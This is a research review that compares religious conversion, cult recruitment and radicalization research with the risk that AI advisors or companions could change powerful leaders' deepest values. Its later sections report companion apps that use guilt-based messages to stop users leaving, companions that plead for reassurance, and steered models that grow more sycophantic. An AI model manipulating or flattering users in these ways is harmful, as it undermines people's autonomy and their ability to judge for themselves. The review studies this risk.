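# Religious conversion, cult recruitment and radicalization as models of how AI could change a decision-maker's deepest values

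## What counts as a deep value change, and the conditions conversion research found

Religious conversion, cult recruitment and radicalization can lead adults to live for different ends. Sociologists have studied the first two most closely in new religious movements, scholars' neutral name for groups that outsiders often call cults. Heads of government, ministers, generals and chief executives make choices that bind many other people, and they can now consult an AI system about those choices at any hour. The sociologists' findings bear on how such a system could change what one of these people ultimately wants, and not only what he or she believes. For human persuaders, sociologists have proposed a set of mostly social conditions for such a change, some much better supported than others.

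### Changed beliefs and changed commitments

A terminal commitment, or deep value, is something a person values for its own sake and uses to judge other aims. Suppose a woman is saving for a larger house because she thinks her family would be happier in it. A friend shows her that the mortgage would leave them short every month, and she drops the plan. Her belief about the house has changed, but she still wants her family to be happy. Suppose instead that over a year she comes to hold that serving God matters more than anyone's comfort, and she gives the savings to a mission. Facts about mortgages did not cause this change and would not reverse it, because she now weighs the facts by a different standard.

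A change in beliefs and a change in deep values can look the same from outside. A prime minister may leave a treaty because she has new intelligence about the other side, or because she no longer cares about peace for its own sake, and her announcement might be the same in both cases.

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) defines conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world, with its ultimate values, for another. The definition covers secular cases, and one of the paper's own examples is a move from Catholicism to Communism. *Issues in the Sociology and Psychology of Religious Conversion* (Snook, Williams and Horgan, 2019) reviews several competing definitions and describes religious conversion as committing to the beliefs of a new tradition while moving away from earlier ones. The 1965 definition is a better fit for studying what a powerful person ultimately wants,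 because it includes values, while the 2019 description focuses on beliefs.

Recruitment means joining a group, with or without conversion. James T. Richardson notes in the *Conversion* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society that people who study social movements prefer "recruitment" because it refers to participation, whereas "conversion" refers more to beliefs and feelings. Radicalization means coming to hold extreme political or religious aims, or coming to accept violence for them. Many people hold such opinions without acting on them. In AI research, sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, whether or not the user's commitments change. An AI advisor is a system that someone consults for decisions, and an AI companion is one that someone turns to for company or emotional support, though one system may be both.

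Changes of commitment also differ in size. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, use the sociologist Richard Travisano's 1970 distinction between conversion and "alternation". Conversion is a radical reorganization of a person's identity, meaning and life, while alternation is a milder change in which the new outlook is a variation on the old one. A lifelong churchgoer who moves to a stricter congregation has probably alternated, while an atheist who enters a monastery has converted. I use "alternation" in Travisano's sense here, which is almost the reverse of its original meaning. The sociologist Peter Berger had coined the term for a near-total transformation of identity, as Karlenzig explains in an encyclopedia entry on it.

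The line between alternation and conversion is also hard to draw. Rambo (1989), in *Conversion*, treats both partial versus total change and sudden versus gradual change as continuums. Greil and Rudy admit that they had more trouble with the degree of identity change than with any other variable when they sorted groups into types. A political leader may be more likely to undergo the milder change. A finance minister who has always valued both growth and equality could slowly stop caring about equality and still keep most of her old outlook, but the consequences for everyone else could be large.

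### A study of 21 converts

The most cited account of how conversion happens is based on one small group, the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of what became the Unification Church. John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied them in the early 1960s and disguised the names in their article, calling Moon "Mr. Chang" and his doctrine the "Divine Precepts". A missionary from Korea had arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years. The group then moved to a large West Coast city, and by the end of 1964 it had more than 150 adherents. They expected God to restore the world to a Garden of Eden by 1967. They typically shared houses and flats, put their wages from menial jobs into a common fund, and spent their free time looking for recruits.

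Lofland and Stark mainly used participant observation, in which a researcher takes part in a group's life while recording it. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less intensively for another year. They also drew on interviews with the converts, their families and workmates, and people who showed some interest but never converted. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts, and they had full information on every part of their model for 15 of them. Most of the converts were white, Protestant and under 35, from small towns and the lower middle class.

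Because anyone can claim to believe, Lofland and Stark distinguished two grades of convert. The four verbal converts professed the doctrine, and the core members accepted them as sincere, but they took no active part. Total converts also gave time, money and labour. The distinction matters for any comparison with powerful people, because a leader who only talks differently poses a very different problem from one who governs differently.

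### The seven conditions

Lofland and Stark listed seven conditions for total conversion. They thought each was necessary and all seven together were sufficient. Three are predisposing, meaning they describe the person before any contact with the group. If converts differ from other people in these respects, the difference is a selection effect, not something the group caused.

The first is tension, a strongly felt gap between someone's life and how they imagine it should be. Its sources varied widely among the converts, from unhappy marriages and failed businesses to a frustrated wish to be an important religious figure. Lofland and Stark conceded that many Americans have the same kinds of troubles, but thought the converts had felt them more acutely and for longer.

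The second condition is a religious problem-solving outlook. People under strain can explain it in psychiatric terms and try to change themselves, explain it in political terms and try to change society, or look for its source and cure in an unseen realm. Only the religious explanation leads towards a religious group, and Lofland and Stark attributed the scarcity of converts largely to the popularity of the other two. They added that people with any of these outlooks may also put up with the strain, deal with it directly (by getting a divorce, for example), or distract themselves with work or drink.

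The third predisposing condition is seekership. Future converts had found the ordinary churches inadequate and saw themselves as searching for a better system of religious meaning. Some went from church to church, and others read about reincarnation and the occult. Lofland and Stark found that they shared only two beliefs before converting, that spirits intervene in the material world and that everything in it exists for a purpose. Their beliefs did not have to be close to the group's doctrine, and the expectation that the world would soon end came with conversion.

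The other four conditions are situational. The fourth is a turning point, when an old course of life has finished, failed or broken off, and the person has both a reason and an opportunity to do something else. Among the converts, the usual causes were a recent move, a lost job, or leaving school or university. The fifth is an affective bond, a personal, emotional tie between the potential convert and at least one believer, which either forms at this stage or already exists. The sixth is that outside ties, attachments to people who do not share the belief and might argue against it, are missing or no longer influence the person.

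According to Lofland and Stark, these six conditions are enough to produce a verbal convert. The seventh, intensive interaction, turns a verbal convert into a total one. By intensive interaction they meant daily and even hourly access to committed members, which in practice required living close to them.

How the conditions combine matters as much as what they are. Lofland and Stark called their model "value-added", a term they took from the sociologist Neil Smelser, and pictured it as a funnel. The group wanted to convert all of America, so every American started at the wide end, and each condition reduced the number who remained available. Conditions that are each fairly common can therefore still leave very few converts. If, purely for illustration, one person in five met the first condition, one in five of those met the second, and so on, about one person in 78,000 would remain after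 seven conditions. The conditions are listed in the order in which they become active, which may differ from the order in which they arise. For example, a friendship with a member may be ten years old before it starts to matter.

If every condition is necessary for conversion, then blocking any one of them prevents it. A minister with one close friend who argues back would be safe, even if all the other conditions were met. If a condition only makes conversion more likely, removing it lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and other influences may raise the risk again.

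Lofland and Stark warned that their model, built from a small set of converts to a minor doctrine, might have few features that generalize, and they left open whether it applied to moves between widely held outlooks. They also doubted that the doctrine had any special hold on these people. Other unusual religious groups would have suited the converts' predispositions about as well, but this one was present, made friends with them and kept them close.

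They reported that all their data conformed to the model. This supports the model less than it seems to, because they had built it from the same cases, so it had to be tested on other groups.

### Which conditions later researchers kept

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) was the fullest early test of that model. Snow and Phillips studied the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant a phrase to a sacred scroll and try to recruit others to do the same. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert, attending about three meetings a week. He and Phillips added interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail for most of the comparisons.

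Snow and Phillips found little support for the three predisposing conditions. Only 22 percent of the converts had looked to religion for the source or solution of their problems before they met the movement, and Snow and Phillips used the same figure for the share who had been religious seekers. A larger share, 35 percent, had relied on what they called physiological remedies, among them drugs, alcohol, dieting and exercise. Tension may not have set the converts apart either. Their testimonies mentioned an average of about three personal problems each, but survey evidence suggested that other Americans had plenty of problems too. In a 1957 University of Michigan survey, roughly 41 percent of the adults who answered reported trouble in their marriages and 75 percent reported trouble raising their children. Several members also said that they had noticed their problems only after they began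 to chant.

Turning points posed a similar difficulty. In 72 percent of the usable testimonies, the convert mentioned an event that could count as one, such as a divorce, a lost job or the military draft. But the converts seldom called these events turning points. They used the term for a later moment, well into membership, when they first felt at one with the movement. Snow and Phillips concluded that the turning point was better understood as a result of conversion than as a cause.

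Converts also did not have to lose their outside ties, and many of those ties grew stronger. Snow and Phillips suggested that the 1965 group differed because Nichiren Shoshu members did not live communally and their movement had worked hard to appear respectable.

The evidence supported two conditions, affective bonds with group members and intensive interaction. Friends or relatives had recruited 82 percent of the converts, and Snow's observation of the rest suggested that they too stayed only after forming a bond with someone in the group. Intensive interaction seemed to matter even more once contact had begun. Snow and Phillips argued that conversion of any kind is highly improbable without both. The abstract and conclusions of their 1980 article both name affective bonds alongside intensive interaction, although Greil and Rudy later wrote that Snow and Phillips had found only intensive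 interaction to be essential.

A sample made up only of converts can show that a condition is not necessary for conversion, if some of them lack it. But it cannot show that the conditions they share made them convert. That would also require knowing how many people had a close friend in Nichiren Shoshu and went to the meetings but never took up the faith. The evidence that the predisposing conditions are not strict requirements is therefore stronger than the evidence that bonds and interaction cause conversion.

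Greil and Rudy widened the comparison to ten case studies, all they could find with enough information on all seven conditions. Besides the Unification Church and Nichiren Shoshu, these covered Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, the Mormons, a Mormon breakaway group, a UFO cult, an occult church and two Christian communities. Affective bonds were important in eight of the ten, weak outside ties in six, seekership in six and, according to their text, intensive interaction in all ten.

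That last figure is too high. Greil and Rudy's own summary table lists "no evidence" for interaction in the Mormon case. The UFO cult discouraged close contact between members, and it qualifies only because Greil and Rudy broadened the condition to include heavy involvement in a group's goals. Under the original definition, which required daily access to committed believers, the count is eight, the same as for affective bonds.

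The exceptions are also the weakest cases of conversion. The researchers who studied the Mormons offered no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed, and those who studied the UFO cult said that its members were already devoted to the occult and had not changed drastically. Setting such cases aside risks circular reasoning, since one could protect any theory by declaring that the exceptions were not real conversions. But here the reasons for doubt are largely unrelated to whether the recruits had friends in the group.

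The table below puts the two tests together. Its last two columns show how many groups Greil and Rudy marked with a plain "yes", first out of all ten and then out of the five whose members they judged to have converted rather than merely alternated.

| Condition | Snow and Phillips on Nichiren Shoshu | Greil and Rudy: all ten groups | Greil and Rudy: five "conversion" groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Not necessary | 7 | 5 |
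| Religious problem-solving outlook | Not necessary | 6 | 3 |
| Seekership | Not necessary | 6 | 4 |
| Turning point | More a result than a cause | 5 | 4 |
| Affective bond | Essential | 8 | 5 |
| Weak outside ties | Not necessary | 6 | 4 |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | 9 | 5 |

Greil and Rudy thought that seekership and outside ties varied mostly with the kind of group. Some movements, like the early Unification Church and Hare Krishna, carried a stigma and asked recruits to leave their jobs and families. People seldom joined these groups unless they were already searching, and members who kept their old friends would have heard constant criticism. Other movements, like Nichiren Shoshu, let people go on with ordinary lives, so they could recruit through existing friendships and had less need to shield members from outside criticism. A head of government who consults an AI system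 keeps the same office, household and staff and attracts little stigma, so movements like Nichiren Shoshu seem the closer comparison. Keeping outside ties may therefore be less of a safeguard than the 1965 model implies.

### Rewritten pasts

In the last column of the table, tension scores as high as the two surviving conditions, but Greil and Rudy set it aside, along with the religious outlook and the turning point. Their main reason for setting aside tension and turning points was the source of the evidence. Researchers usually learn about a convert's earlier life from the convert, after the conversion, and someone who has taken on a new view of the world also sees the past through it. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) identifies converts by how they talk and reason, and counts this reinterpretation of the past as one sign of conversion. If that is right, a convert's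 memory of years of misery may be a result of the same conversion the sociologist is using it to explain.

Evidence of tension was absent or patchy in three of the ten case studies, the same three where Greil and Rudy saw the least sign of real conversion. In one, a Christian community called Crusade House, only the residents who felt that their lives had changed drastically reported high tension beforehand. The interviews fit two explanations. Tension may be needed for a deep change, or, as Greil and Rudy point out, people who feel that they have changed deeply may come to perceive tension in their past.

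McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, extends the objection using the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. Any story needs a problem that starts it, a main character whose nature makes the ending plausible, and usually a moment of recognition when the outcome comes to seem inevitable. Lofland and Stark's conditions of tension, a religious outlook, seekership and a turning point match these parts almost one for one, so the two may have partly recorded the structure of a well-made story. An interviewer would tend to reinforce this structure, because if a convert didn't mention an early interest in religion, it would be natural to ask about one. Groups also teach their members how the story should go. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, tend to describe a slow, measured recognition of the truth, with little of the drama that Moon's followers reported.

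People really do have bad years before they convert, and McKinnon does not accuse converts of making them up. But people also have bad years before they change careers or get divorced, and they pick out different events when they explain those decisions. The research lacks a comparison with people who had similarly bad years and did not convert.

A few studies have included a comparison group. Greil and Rudy describe one in which Max Heirich compared Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement with a matched sample who had not. Many of the joiners reported high stress, but not noticeably more than the others did. Marc Galanter measured people's state of mind while they were attending a Unification Church workshop, so he did not have to rely on their memories. They scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members. Because the two results differ, the role of tension is unsettled,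 and the critics have not shown that unhappiness makes no difference.

Some parts of a convert's account are more trustworthy than others. Greil and Rudy trust recollections of events more than recollections of feelings, since other people can confirm that a convert moved to San Francisco in a certain month but not that it was a time of great inner strain. This strengthens the evidence for the social conditions, because a researcher can establish who introduced whom, and a participant observer can watch friendships form while the newcomer still has doubts, as Lofland and Stark did. McKinnon, though sceptical of the model, accepts that later research has largely confirmed its claim that most converts hear the message from someone they already have a relationship with. Still, part of the reason bonds and interaction have better support than tension may be that they are easier to observe, not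 that they are stronger causes.

Scholars have also disagreed, as McKinnon notes, about whether intensive interaction is part of the process of conversion or follows from it. People who have begun to believe something naturally seek out others who believe it. Lofland and Stark's best evidence on this question is that several of their converts professed the doctrine for many months but became total converts only after the missionary had moved in with two of them and lived a few dozen yards from the others. This makes it plausible that interaction helps cause conversion, though the evidence concerns very few people.

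### Joining without converting

The other main fault is that in many studies of conversion, researchers count who joined a group and assume that those people also took on its values. Greil and Rudy collect several reasons to doubt this assumption. People in the Hare Krishna movement could be committed to taking part long before they understood or accepted its ideas. Active members of the UFO cult had lasting private doubts about what their leaders taught. Researchers also treated each group as a single case, as if everyone in it had arrived with the same background and gone through the same change.

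The 1965 study has this problem too. Lofland and Stark defined conversion by ultimate values, but they could observe only whether people professed belief with apparent sincerity, won the approval of core members, and gave time and money. A lonely person might do all three to keep new friends, and might leave on finding better company. Studying deep value change requires some sign that a person's ultimate values have changed, for instance that they now give up things they used to value for their own sake, and keep doing so when the friends are not there to see it.

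Discussions of AI could easily repeat the mistake of early conversion research, which treated membership as evidence of conversion. A minister who consults an AI advisor all day, quotes it in meetings and grows fond of it has been recruited, in a loose sense, as a user. A study that recorded only this use and fondness would not show whether the minister's ultimate goals had changed.

### What remains of the model

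None of the surviving evidence requires a special psychological technique to explain it. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society entry describes field research in which recruits to new religious movements usually acted on their own volition, weighed the alternatives, and negotiated over what they would have to do and believe. It contrasts this research with a rival school that explained conversion as "brainwashing" of more or less helpless recruits. Lofland later urged researchers to look at how people convert themselves. Snow and Phillips replied that people can only convert themselves to something they have already come across and learned to find attractive, and that they learn this from other people. The two positions are compatible, because a person can choose every step freely even if friends determine which steps come to mind.

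Greil and Rudy similarly held that conversion works through the same processes as any other socialization. They recommended dropping the search for a fixed sequence of stages. In their view, there are as many conversion processes as there are kinds of organization in which people convert, but in all of them a person gradually comes to see the world as a new circle of companions sees it. More recently, *American Conversions to Eastern Orthodox Christianity* (Medvedeva, 2024) describes conversions to a long-established church as resocialization into a new group, which involves unlearning earlier ideas and practices.

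The evidence supports a shorter and looser list of conditions than the original model. Affective bonds and intensive interaction have the best support, although the studies behind them rarely include people who had both and did not convert. Weak outside ties also belong on the list, but they seem to matter most where the people around the convert would object. Tension and turning points may make some people more receptive, but nobody can establish that from converts' memories alone, and a religious outlook or a history of seeking is clearly not required in every group. The comparison with AI systems therefore has to start from personal ties, contact with people who disagree, and long immersion among those who share a view. Lofland and Stark defined all of these in terms of human beings. The bond was with a believer, and the interaction was with people who had already given their lives to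 the cause. An AI system can offer the same hourly access without believing in anything, and conversion research has not tested whether such access is enough.

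## Personal ties that form before belief

Young Oon Kim, the missionary who won the first American converts to Moon's movement, first spoke at public events, but no listener converted. Her first converts were three friends she got to know after she began lodging with one of them. Their husbands followed, and then workmates, old friends and relatives. Sean Everton, who studies social networks at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tells this story in the blog post *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013). According to Stark, when he and Lofland started watching the group, it "had never succeeded in attracting a stranger".

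Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion largely means coming to accept the opinions of one's friends. They also met people who liked the doctrine but never joined, which they attributed to those people's many ties with others who disapproved. On this account, agreeing with the doctrine matters less than the balance between friends inside the group and friends outside it. Stark later described conversion as "bringing one's religious behavior into alignment with that of one's friends and family" (quoted in Everton's *Networks and Religion*). But this version refers to behaviour, and people can act as their friends do without wanting anything new.

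### From liking to agreement

If the claim is right, a friend changes someone's commitments roughly as follows. A believer and a newcomer meet for a reason unrelated to belief, such as renting a room, and like each other. As they spend time together, the newcomer sees how the believer treats people and copes with trouble. The newcomer starts to trust the believer's judgment on everyday matters, and later gives it weight on questions neither of them can check, such as what God wants. Eventually the newcomer agrees, perhaps after months of attending meetings for the company.

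Mormon recruiters deliberately formed personal ties before discussing belief. An article in their church's official magazine told members to form close personal ties with non-Mormons, to play down or avoid religion while doing so, and to mention their faith only later.

People side with friends partly out of trust and partly for fear of losing them. Everton reviews research on dense networks, in which a person's friends also know each other. Members notice when someone breaks the rules, gossip about it, and can withdraw their friendship, so everyone has a reason to conform whatever they privately think. One of his examples is church attendance among Black Americans around 1980. In the rural South, 41 percent of those surveyed went to church a few times a month, compared with 21 percent outside the South. The sociologists Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat argued that some of these intermittent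 churchgoers had little wish to attend and went just often enough to keep their standing. Contact with friends predicted attendance in the South but not elsewhere, which fits their argument, although Everton calls such contact a weak measure of a person's social network.

The difference matters for deep values. A minister who takes up a colleague's cause because she trusts his judgment may well keep it after he leaves politics, but she will probably drop it if she took it up to stay on good terms with him.

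### How many join through someone they know

The best-known figures come from the Mormon Church, which keeps detailed records of its missionary work. In a 1980 article, Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge used records covering all the missionaries in Washington state in 1976 and 1977. When missionaries knocked on doors at random, 0.1 percent of contacts led to a conversion. The rate was 7 percent when a member had suggested the person but the missionaries did not say who had sent them, and 8 percent when they did. It was about 50 percent when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

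David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, also writing in 1980, compared published figures for a range of movements, from Catholic Pentecostals to the March of Dimes, a health charity. All but one had recruited more than half of their members through relatives, friends or acquaintances, and several had recruited more than 90 percent this way. The exception was Hare Krishna, which told its members to cut their ties with outsiders. This left members with no outside friends to bring in, so the movement had to look for recruits in public places. People can therefore join a very demanding group without already knowing any of its members. These recruits may still have formed bonds before joining, because a stranger who stops to talk in the street can make friends at the temple the next week.

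The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied radicalization in what he called the global Salafi jihad, the violent movement that included al-Qaeda. His 2004 study found that 83 percent of members had joined through a social tie. Sageman thought that grievances such as anger at American policy might enlarge the pool of possible recruits, but that generally only people with a tie to the movement joined.

A high percentage of this kind can mislead, because it partly reflects how people are able to find the group. A secret network cannot advertise and has to be wary of strangers, so most of its recruits would come through existing members even if friendship never changed anyone's mind. Groups that do advertise seem to have a more mixed intake. *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (Times and Seasons, 2022) covers 166 early Mormons in Kirtland, Ohio, for whom there are records of how they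 first heard of the church. Of these, 47 percent heard of it through missionaries or printed materials, though some may have known members already. In *Sects & Stats* (2014), Lewis argues from data on several new religions that social networks are not always the main first point of contact, and that the balance shifts as a movement develops. Both findings are compatible with Lofland and Stark, who cared less about how people first heard of a group than about whom they had grown close to by the time they believed.

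Ties also affect who stays. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the imminent end of the world and had grown mainly through families. Of the leaders' direct kin, 14 percent left, compared with 25 percent of members connected to the leaders more distantly, for example as in-laws, and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. These figures come from a single group, and they are ambiguous in the same way as the church attendance. Living among believing relatives may have kept the doctrine convincing, or people may have stopped believing and stayed because leaving would have cost them their family.

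### Friends who were already alike

People tend to choose friends who resemble them, and friends often share a neighbourhood, an income level and the same worries. If two of them join the same movement a year apart, the second may have followed the first, or both may have responded to the same circumstances, which would be a selection effect. Sageman's 83 percent has the same gap as Snow and Phillips's sample of converts, since it does not count the men's brothers and schoolfriends who stayed away.

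The Mormon figures do not have this gap, because they include the people who did not convert, who were about half of those who met the missionaries in a friend's home. But the figures also hint strongly at selection. The success rate rose from 0.1 to 7 percent when a member had suggested the person, even though the missionaries never mentioned that member. Mentioning the member's name added only one percentage point. Perhaps the member had already made the church seem attractive, or perhaps members suggested the people they thought most likely to be interested. The 50 percent success rate in friends' homes also mostly describes people near the end of the process. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) notes that missionaries often become involved after friends or relatives have already brought someone to a serious level of interest. Friends who avoided talking about religion would rarely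 have been invited to meet them.

Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, also covers people who stayed home. According to Everton's blog post, the main difference between the students who went and those who didn't was whether they had a tie to someone who was going or already involved in civil rights work. This is good evidence that ties turn sympathy into action, but weaker evidence that they change deep values, since students who considered going presumably cared about racial equality already.

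The order of events weakens the objection a little, because Kim's landlady became her friend before either of them could have known that the landlady would convert. Kinship ties are less open to the objection than friendships, since people do not choose their relatives for their religious opinions, although relatives share an upbringing. The cleanest test would be to give some people a believing friend at random and compare them with everyone else. Randomized trials of religious programmes do not isolate the effect of friendship, because they provide teaching and company together.

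So the case that personal ties affect who joins and who stays is strong, but hardly any of these studies measured deep values.

### Assigning people an AI companion

Researchers can run something close to the missing experiment with AI systems. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model that researchers can modify. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. They used five settings. At −1 the model was cold and formal, while at +1 it was warm, joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences of its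 own, and showed an interest in the user's life.

Each person was randomly assigned a setting, so the people who talked to the warm versions were not lonelier or more trusting to begin with. The topic, either personal matters or UK policy, was also assigned at random, as was whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and then answered questions a month later.

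The table gives the average difference between people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions and people who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI systems seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
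| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (no detectable effect) |

An AI system can therefore produce some of the feelings of a friendship, and those feelings come from how it behaves as well as from who uses it. They were mild, however, and on average people still rated even the warm versions as more like a tool than a friend. At the end of the month, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice those after a single session, but Kirk and colleagues caution that this comparison is only suggestive because they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

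Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.3, so ordinary commercial systems are already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

The attachment also developed differently from the friendships sociologists described among converts. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People felt less understood as the month went on in every condition, and this decline was faster with the warmer models. Sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Nearly a quarter of the participants came to want the AI more while liking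 it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one. Converts normally enjoy their friends' company more as the months pass, and a bond that starts to feel emptier after four weeks may not last long enough to change anyone's deepest values.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month, even though the personal group rated their conversations as less helpful. A head of government who consults an AI system only about tax bands and troop numbers would resemble the policy group. Her reliance could grow if she began to discuss her worries about her marriage or her place in history.

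Other studies suggest that these effects have limits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The people who grow most attached may also be unusual from the start. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which participants who already trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it became more dependent on it. Many people also stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Almost two-thirds of the original sample did not answer it, so the true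 share could be quite different.

### Whether attachment leads to agreement

These trials give good evidence of liking, but much less for the steps that lead from liking to agreement. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth barely increased reliance and did not increase perceived helpfulness. Earlier research suggests a larger effect on trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews studies in which warmth affected trust in AI more than competence did, and in which warm, competent chatbots were better at persuading people to give to charity. Warmth also nudged people to accept an AI system's answers when they were very unsure themselves. People often feel unsure about what is worth wanting, so a friendly manner might matter more on those questions than in a debate about policy.

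Participants changed their minds only about AI itself. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, they were more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, while a single session had no such effect a month later. This belief seems to grow out of a relationship, and it could affect, for instance, a minister's view of whether AI systems deserve legal protection. But the shift was small, at five points on a 100-point scale, and a person can decide that a machine has feelings without adopting any of its supposed aims.

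Sycophancy also makes it harder for a model to win a user over to a new opinion. A friend who converts a newcomer holds an opinion the newcomer does not yet share, and keeps holding it. In tests of the steered model, sycophantic answers rose from 37 percent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. A system that becomes more agreeable as it becomes friendlier will tend to confirm the commitments its user already has, which could harden a leader's values but would not replace them. However, a model can be friendly without being agreeable. In the trial's policy conversations, the researchers had the model argue for a set position, whatever its level of warmth, and a developer or a foreign government could do the same with a commercial product.

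Arguments can change people's opinions without friendship. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained at a follow-up a median of ten months later. If friends help people keep their beliefs, as the figures from the doomsday group suggest, the effect of a similar argument from an AI companion that someone talks to every day should fade more slowly. Researchers could test this by combining the two designs.

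### A friend that gives nothing up

The friends who converted people to Moon's movement had handed over their wages and moved into shared flats. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures evolve, argued in 2009 that such sacrifices do much to persuade others. People can be misled by someone who professes a belief without holding it, so they look for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that a person without the belief would be unwilling to take. For example, a preacher who praises poverty is more convincing if he is poor.

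An AI system has no savings, career or family to risk, so it cannot make a display of this kind. It can build up a record of good advice, but an advisor that has correctly predicted three elections has shown only that it can forecast elections, not that it cares about democracy or that anyone else should.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). They compared people who heard a robot preach with people who heard a human, at a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot preacher and at a Taoist temple where the researchers assigned worshippers at random. The worshippers found the robots less credible, and those who had heard one showed less religious commitment. An online experiment suggested that this was partly because people doubted whether the machine had the kind of mind a religious leader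 needs.

This is the most direct evidence that machines are poor at passing on deep commitments, but it concerns a sermon from a robot with which the worshippers had no prior relationship. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became somewhat more inclined to attribute a mind to AI after a month of daily conversation, so the worshippers' objection might weaken with familiarity, although the lack of any sacrifice would remain.

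Friends also have some of their influence because they can leave, and AI companions partly imitate this. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that expressed needs and pleaded for reassurance, including one that constantly asked a woman to confirm that she loved him. Users felt responsible for the companion's emotional well-being and under pressure to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when someone tried to say goodbye. These tactics only press people to keep using the app, whereas a congregation can make its friendship depend on what a member does and professes. A companion app that did the same would drive away customers, although a developer who cared more about influence than revenue might accept that.

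Finally, a user's tie to an AI system usually doesn't bring him into a community of believers. Kim's early converts were married to each other, worked together and had known each other for years, so each new believer made the belief more normal for the rest. An AI user's friends have no reason to notice or mind if he ignores what the system told him.

### Asking an AI system what is right

People nevertheless turn to AI systems for moral guidance, and religious people do so more than others. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. The more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Each correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, education,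 income, social status and politics.

The result seems to conflict with the findings on robot preachers, but worshippers may object to a machine that preaches and still be happy to consult one at home. Religious people sought more moral advice in general, including from friends, family and other sources unrelated to religion or AI, and this habit explained most of the link. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on moral questions explained a smaller part. That part is less certain, because in the second study religious people were not clearly more likely to hold this view once the researchers had adjusted for the same background factors.

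Zheng and colleagues measured how often people asked for advice and don't claim that people followed it. Their surveys also took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether asking an AI system changes anyone's values. The surveys do suggest that people usually consult chatbots in addition to their existing advisors. In the second study, the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people who had more human and other sources to turn to, though not on every measure. A president who talks to an AI system every night and to a sceptical old friend every weekend still hears from someone who can disagree with the AI.

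## Losing contact with people who disagree

A friend or relative outside a group can hold someone back from joining it. The outsider notices the change, objects to it, and makes clear that going further could end the relationship. Lofland and Stark saw this happen to a newly married student in his last year at the state university. He had grown close to Kim and to a core member they called Lester, and tentatively begun to profess the doctrine. His wife tried to accept it too, but at the group's gatherings she seemed nervous, embarrassed and even ashamed. One night before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and did not lose all belief in it until months later.

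The student left because he felt torn between his new friends and his wife. Nobody had refuted the doctrine, and he still believed it after he left. Outside ties may therefore change people's behavior first and their beliefs only later, once they no longer spend their evenings with believers.

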